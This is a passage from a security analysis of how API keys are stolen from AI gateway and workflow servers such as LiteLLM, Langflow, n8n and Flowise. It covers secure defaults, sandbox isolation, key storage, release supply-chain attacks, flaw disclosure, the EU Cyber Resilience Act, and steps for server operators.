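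A provider can also lose money when a customer's key is stolen. A small firm may never pay a huge bill, but the provider still has to pay for the computing. When the stolen key runs on free credits, as METR's did, the provider bears the whole cost. Stolen use also takes up capacity that the provider could sell to someone else. Anthropic says its limits are meant to reduce misuse and manage capacity, so they can help both the provider and its customers.

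These incentives vary with the victim. A provider has good reason to stop a thief who is using free credits, a new account or the account of a customer who can't pay. It has the least reason to act when the victim is a large company that pays its bills without checking them closely, especially if the provider has spare computing capacity. Large companies can compensate by demanding better controls before they sign a contract, but small firms can't.

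OpenAI's new controls in 2026 suggest that providers will add protections even if they lose revenue. OpenAI may have added them because of thefts, pressure from large customers or competition, and the dates alone don't show which mattered most. Making providers bear part of the loss from stolen keys would give them more reason to detect theft early, even when the customer could afford to pay.

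## What framework maintainers can do

A provider's spending cap limits the damage after someone steals a key. Maintainers can act earlier because they decide a server's default behavior. They also decide who can publish new versions and how much to tell operators about the server's flaws.

### Safe settings from the first launch

The easiest improvement is to require a login by default. Wiz lists Langflow and Flowise among many AI products that ship without one, and advises operators to treat any such server on the public internet as already compromised. Flowise's missing login is probably limited to versions before 3.0.1.

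A login key also has to be secret, so an example key published in a setup guide offers no protection. The server can generate a random key at first launch and show it to the operator, as Jupyter, a popular program for running Python in a web browser, has done for years. Random keys are less convenient for a company that runs several copies of a gateway, because all the copies need the same master key. Such a gateway could refuse to start until the operator supplies a key, and reject the published example. Some gateways would stop working after an update, but anyone who has read the guide can already get into those.

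Maintainers can also set a server to listen only on the machine's loopback address, so that other computers can't reach it. Containers make this harder because Docker normally opens a container's published ports on all of the machine's network interfaces, but a maintainer's setup file can limit those ports to the loopback address.

Accepting only local connections by default is weak protection without a login. Ollama has this default, yet many Ollama servers are open to the internet, presumably because operators changed the setting to share a model with colleagues. The database program Redis makes remote access depend on having a password. Without one, a Redis server rejects connections from other machines unless the operator changes its configuration.

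The table shows what the four main products have changed.

| Product | Login | Code from users |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Code checker requires a login since 1.3.0; auto-login still on by default in 1.12.8 | Checker no longer runs code since 1.10.1; optional sandbox since 1.12.0 |
| n8n | Operator creates an owner account during setup | Code steps run in a separate process by default since 2.0 |
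| LiteLLM | Strangers no longer become administrators on gateways without a key since 1.82.0; setup guide still used the example key in September 2026 | New sandbox for testing guardrails since 1.83.11, inside the gateway's own process |
| Flowise | Required by default since 3.0.1 | Tool settings no longer run as code since 3.0.6 |

### Why isolation is sturdier than filtering

A filter, such as the one n8n used for expressions, lets a user's code run inside the program that holds the keys, so one trick the developers missed can expose the keys.

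LiteLLM had the same problem. According to DepScope, a database of software bugs, its developers wrote their own sandbox for testing custom guardrails. An administrator could escape it by manipulating bytecode, the low-level instructions Python produces from source code, and then run code as root in the default container. Version 1.83.11 replaced this sandbox with RestrictedPython, an established library that allows only part of the language. More people have examined RestrictedPython, so it is probably a better filter, but researchers have found escapes from it too.

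DepScope's *litellm known bugs* describes another case, in which LiteLLM's feature for testing prompt templates had no sandbox and ran code hidden in a template. Anyone with a valid key could use the feature to read provider keys from the gateway's process. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw.

With isolation, the developers assume that an attacker will get past any restrictions in the language, and keep the keys somewhere else. For a workflow step that tidies up an invoice number, it could work like this:

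1. The main server sends the user's code and the invoice number to a separate worker process.
2. The worker runs in its own container, under an account with few rights. It has no access to the database, the encryption key or the main server's environment variables.
3. The operating system blocks network connections that the step doesn't need and stops the worker if it uses too much time or memory.
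4. The worker returns the tidied number as plain data, which the main server never runs as code.

An attacker who escapes the language's restrictions now controls a nearly empty container. To reach the keys, they need another flaw in the operating system or in the link between the worker and the main server.

CVE-2026-0863, an n8n flaw from January 2026, let a user with an account escape the restrictions on Python code steps. The attacker could take over n8n itself if the code ran on the same machine, but got only the container if the operator had put the worker that runs the code in a separate container. Version 2.0 didn't prevent the later escapes through expressions, because n8n still ran expressions in its main process.

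Isolation takes more work and can slow a workflow down. Users also want their code to call outside services, which requires credentials. The main server can make those calls and return only the answers, but then it has to check the worker's requests. Setup files can also weaken isolation. Kestra ran its workflows in a container, but its official setup file gave that container control of Docker, which removed most of the protection.

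### Limiting what an intruder finds

If an intruder gets into the main server anyway, the damage depends on how the server stores its keys. LiteLLM's maintainers could require a separate encryption secret at installation instead of falling back on the master key. A leaked master key and a copied database would then no longer be enough to read the provider keys.

A stronger method is to keep the keys in a separate service, such as a cloud platform's secret store. The gateway authenticates to that service and fetches a key when it needs one. If a provider issues short-lived tokens, the gateway may not need permanent keys.

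| Storage of provider access | Thief copies only the database | Thief runs a program on the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Database, encrypted with a key derived from the master key | Can read the keys if they also have the master key | Gets every key |
| Database, encrypted with a separate secret on the server | Can't read the keys, even with the master key | Gets every key |
| Separate key service | Finds no keys | Can request keys until the operator cuts off access; the service can log each request |
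| Short-lived provider tokens | Finds no permanent keys | Can request tokens until the operator cuts off access; copied tokens soon expire |

None of these methods stops an intruder who stays on the gateway, but the last two let the operator end the theft without replacing dozens of keys.

Gateways often have much broader cloud permissions than they need. A gateway that uses two models on Bedrock needs permission to call those two, but not to read stored files or create users. Maintainers can list the minimum permissions in their setup guides so that operators don't have to work them out. LiteLLM could also block requests to the internal address that provides a cloud server's credentials, which Shriki showed an administrator could reach.

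Keys can also end up in logs. LiteLLM disclosed on 18 March 2026 that some custom guardrails caused the gateway to record users' login headers, including API keys, in plain text. Even with an encrypted database, administrators could read the keys in the spending logs, and so could anyone with access to the monitoring data.

Masking secrets in logs can itself cause failures. In August, a LiteLLM developer applied an existing masking function to the records of failed requests. The function copied those records in a way that roughly doubled their size with every retry. On 7–9 September, one customer's gateways ran out of memory and failed repeatedly, with one process reaching 61 gigabytes.

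### Protecting the release itself

The two LiteLLM attacks tested most of the usual release safeguards. In March, the weak point was the Trivy scanner, a tool in the build pipeline. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* explains that the pipeline fetched Trivy by a version label, which whoever controls it can move to different code. The pipeline therefore ran the poisoned scanner automatically. Pinning Trivy to the fingerprint of one exact copy would have kept the poisoned one out, although someone would have had to update the fingerprint for each new version.

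The maintainers then separated the steps of the build. Dholakia says in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that tests and security scans now run in isolated environments, so a compromised scanner should no longer be able to reach the publishing credentials.

They also adopted Trusted Publishing, which PyPI (2026) had recommended to LiteLLM and to telnyx, another package the attackers poisoned. When a release job starts, GitHub gives it a signed statement naming the repository and the job. PyPI checks this against the maintainers' settings and issues an upload token that expires within minutes.

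In October, the intruder defeated or avoided each of these safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | What happened in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of changes to the release repository | One person changing what the pipeline publishes | Held until the intruder disabled it with an owner's token |
| Approval by two people | One person publishing alone | The intruder used two engineers' stolen tokens |
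| Approval by a device in the office | Someone publishing with stolen tokens alone | LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week |
| Trusted Publishing | Uploads with a stolen publishing credential | PyPI accepted the upload because it came from the real pipeline |
| Signed container images | Tampering after the build | The pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Pinned build tools | A poisoned tool entering the build | Irrelevant, because the intruder already controlled the release |

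An owner's token could override GitHub's rules, so it would have been safer to put the final approval by a protected device in a separate system with its own login. That would also delay genuine releases, including urgent security fixes, if the person with the device was asleep.

Maintainers could also compare the finished package with the public source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, treats a mismatch between the two as a warning sign. Both LiteLLM attacks would have produced a mismatch, because in March the attackers uploaded their own packages and in October the pipeline fetched its code from a malicious copy. An outside service could make the comparison before the registry publishes a new version.

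In November, LiteLLM also changed how it signs releases, starting with a test version of 1.111.0. The pipeline now authenticates itself each time and receives a temporary signing certificate, so there is no permanent signing key to steal. But an intruder who controls the pipeline could still get a valid signature. On 23 November, LiteLLM announced that the security company Trail of Bits had helped harden the software and that more fixes were coming.

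### How much an advisory should reveal

Maintainers usually announce a flaw when they release the fix, so operators know why to update, but attackers read the announcement too. Langflow's advisory for CVE-2026-33017 apparently contained enough detail for somebody to build an exploit within 20 hours. A maintainer could instead publish only the fixed version and the severity, and explain the flaw later.

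This gains less time than it used to, because anyone can compare the new source code with the old and ask an AI model what the change was meant to prevent. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) says that LiteLLM now expects attacks to follow a release instead of the advisory. Wiz says that attackers often exploit flaws in open-source AI software as soon as a fix appears in the code, before the flaw has a CVE number. Neither company says how often this happens.

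Operators need details to judge whether a flaw affects them. In its notice about the Starlette flaw, for example, LiteLLM said that a server was vulnerable only under three conditions. An operator whose server didn't meet them could wait for the next routine update. If the notice had given only a severity score, every operator would have had to treat the flaw as an emergency.

Operators also need to know whether somebody has already broken in. LiteLLM gave them a search to run on their database history for past attacks through CVE-2026-42208. It is difficult to publish such a search without also showing attackers what a successful attack looks like.

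**Early notice.** LiteLLM tried giving a fix to some operators before publishing it. The fix was for a critical flaw that let strangers become administrators, but the flaw only affected gateways with an enterprise licence. LiteLLM finished the fix on 6 October 2026, put the fixed versions in a private registry, and tried to notify every enterprise customer. It published the fix and the advisory on 27 October.

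Jensen and colleagues call the pilot a success because customers had time to upgrade before the details became public, but they don't say how many did. LiteLLM struggled to make sure that each customer had heard about the fix and installed it, so the secrecy lasted a week longer than planned. Staff also had to build, test and publish every release twice. During those weeks LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule so that it could publish more often. The private registry may be only part of the reason, because the company was also releasing more bug fixes for older versions.

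A private fix can also leak if an intruder gains access to the place where the maintainers keep it. The intruder had full access to LiteLLM's GitHub repositories from 10 October until the attack on 21 October. If the fix was in one of them, the intruder could have read it for eleven days of the embargo.

This flaw was unusually easy to handle privately because it affected only customers with a LiteLLM contract. Most flaws affect anyone who has downloaded the software, and the maintainers don't know who they are. LiteLLM opened a permanent private registry on 12 November and has considered including users of the free version. But attackers could join an open registry, and if the maintainers vet applicants, small operators may get the fix last.

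**Silent fixes.** A maintainer can also release a fix before disclosing the flaw. This protects operators who install every version promptly, but others may see no reason to hurry. LiteLLM included its fix for the Starlette problem in version 1.84.0 and published its notice later, on 1 June, after updating its hosted customers. Until then, people running their own gateways had to install 1.84.0 without the notice's explanation of why it mattered.

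Public records can lag even further behind. OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026), a database of security flaws, lists CVE-2026-145672, a critical LiteLLM flaw that let strangers read files. The listing dates from 6 December, but LiteLLM had published the four fixed versions on 27 October. The listing may be a late record of the enterprise flaw or describe a different flaw that the same versions fixed. Either way, an operator who waited for it would have updated 40 days late.

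**Automatic updates.** Letting servers update themselves is the fastest way to install fixes, but it can also install malware or genuine updates that cause damage. The October malware reached operators whose servers followed LiteLLM's "stable" label. The AI company FutureSearch reports that a change in LiteLLM 1.83.10 removed the labels the company used to track costs. The models kept working and the providers kept charging FutureSearch, but its own billing system stopped deducting anything. LiteLLM had listed the change in its release notes, but FutureSearch's staff missed it. LiteLLM had recommended the same version for fixing CVE-2026-42208.

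In July, LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke prompt caching for some customers who ran Claude Code through Bedrock. The affected teams' daily costs doubled or tripled, with no error message.

Automatic updates are safer if they contain only security fixes. WordPress, the website software, has installed minor updates of this kind by default since 2013. LiteLLM is moving in this direction. In April, it announced that it would reserve the last part of the version number for urgent fixes, and in November it began piloting a long-term-support version, a type that normally receives fixes but few new features.

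On balance, when maintainers release a fix, they should publish the affected versions, the conditions for an attack, a temporary workaround and the signs of a past break-in on the same day. Operators can't make good decisions without this information, and attackers can work out most of it from the code. Maintainers and researchers can hold back a working exploit for a few weeks, because few operators need one immediately.

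### Who is responsible for an exposed server

LiteLLM's maintainers don't treat a missing master key as a flaw in their product, and there is a reasonable argument for this. The operator decides whether a server is reachable from the internet and knows what it is connected to, but the maintainers can't see either. In Wiz's February scan, about 90% of public LiteLLM gateways rejected the example key, so most of their operators had set their own.

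The remaining operators failed in the same few ways, which the maintainers could have predicted. If 103 gateways use the same example key, the guide is a more likely cause than 103 separate mistakes. The maintainers can also fix the default once, so that each operator doesn't have to discover the problem alone. Since 2023, CISA has urged software makers to ship products with the safe settings on and to explain the risks of turning them off.

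Maintainers should be responsible for how the software behaves as installed, and operators for what they change afterwards. An operator who disables a login does so deliberately, but one who installed Langflow with auto-login on may not have known there was a choice.

Limited resources excuse some failures more than others. *August Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, reports 79 security fixes to LiteLLM in one month, including 25 to access control and 23 to the handling of credentials and private data. LiteLLM maintains its four most recent release lines, so applying every fix to all of them would have required 316 separate changes. The team also fixed 375 other bugs that month.

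LiteLLM has paying customers and has hired a director of security, and Langflow belongs to IBM, so both can afford outside audits. LiteLLM brought in the security company Veria Labs after the March attack and started a programme that pays researchers who report ways to attack the release process or get into the gateway without a login. This gives them less reason to look for flaws that require an account, although some of those flaws have let ordinary users take over the server.

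A volunteer project can't do all this. After repeated sandbox escapes in vm2, its maintainer stopped work on it for a time. But a volunteer can add the few lines of code that prevent the software from starting without a key, and can give researchers a private address for reporting flaws.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

In the European Union, some of these responsibilities are now law. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to another device or a network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and its technical requirements follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) points out that before this, companies mostly shared information about flaws voluntarily.

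A company that sells a product has to report two kinds of event: attackers exploiting a flaw in it, and a severe incident that affects its security. TechTarget includes the introduction of malicious code among severe incidents, so a poisoned release would count. The company has to:

- Send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the event.
- Send a fuller notification within 72 hours.
- Send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the fuller notification.
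- Tell affected users what happened and what they can do.

The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. While the EU was drafting the Act, security researchers objected that governments would learn about flaws before a fix existed, and that a leak could expose those flaws. The Act lets the national team delay sharing a report in exceptional cases, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

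The scope of the duty is less clear. TechTarget says that it excludes flaws patched before anyone exploited them. On that reading, Langflow's maintainers would not have to report new attacks that use CVE-2025-3248 against old servers. But the Act's definition requires only reliable evidence that somebody exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission.

The Act treats open-source projects according to their role, and Sorena AI's *CRA Open-Source Software FAQ* (2026) distinguishes manufacturers, stewards and contributors. A manufacturer supplies software commercially under its own name. A steward is an organisation, often a foundation, that provides lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use but doesn't sell it. Contributors, who only add code to someone else's project, have no reporting duty.

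Stewards have to report exploited flaws only to the extent that they help develop the software, and severe incidents only if the incidents affect systems the stewards provide for its development. Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline* adds that stewards can't be fined, and that small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Few of the maintainers discussed here are likely to qualify as stewards. n8n sells paid editions, and its licence isn't open source. BerriAI sells an enterprise version of LiteLLM, so it is probably the manufacturer of at least that version. If BerriAI also counts as the manufacturer of the free version under the Act, it had 24 hours from the morning of 21 October to send an early warning about the poisoned release.

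The 2027 requirements may matter more. Products will need a secure default configuration, and Langflow's auto-login is unlikely to qualify. Where appropriate, security updates will have to install automatically unless the user opts out. Manufacturers will also have to publish information about the flaws they fix. If publishing immediately is too risky, they can wait until users have had a chance to update, which would allow an embargo like LiteLLM's.

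Many companies seem unprepared for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from the year before.

### What only operators can do

Even with safe defaults and careful releases, some work remains for whoever runs the server:

1. **Find every copy and give it an owner.** A maintainer can't warn people it doesn't know about, and LiteLLM had trouble reaching even its paying customers. The owner should subscribe to the maintainer's security notices.
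2. **Keep the server on a private network.** If customers need to reach one part of it, such as the webhook for a support workflow, the operator can expose only that part.
3. **Replace example keys and limit access.** The server should have permission to use only the models it needs, and a firewall should block outgoing connections to unfamiliar addresses.
4. **Watch what the server runs.** Wiz recommends an alert when an AI server opens a command shell, because this can reveal an intruder whichever flaw they used.
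5. **After a break-in, rebuild the server and revoke its keys at each provider.** The operator should create the new keys only after rebuilding, or the intruder may be able to copy those too.
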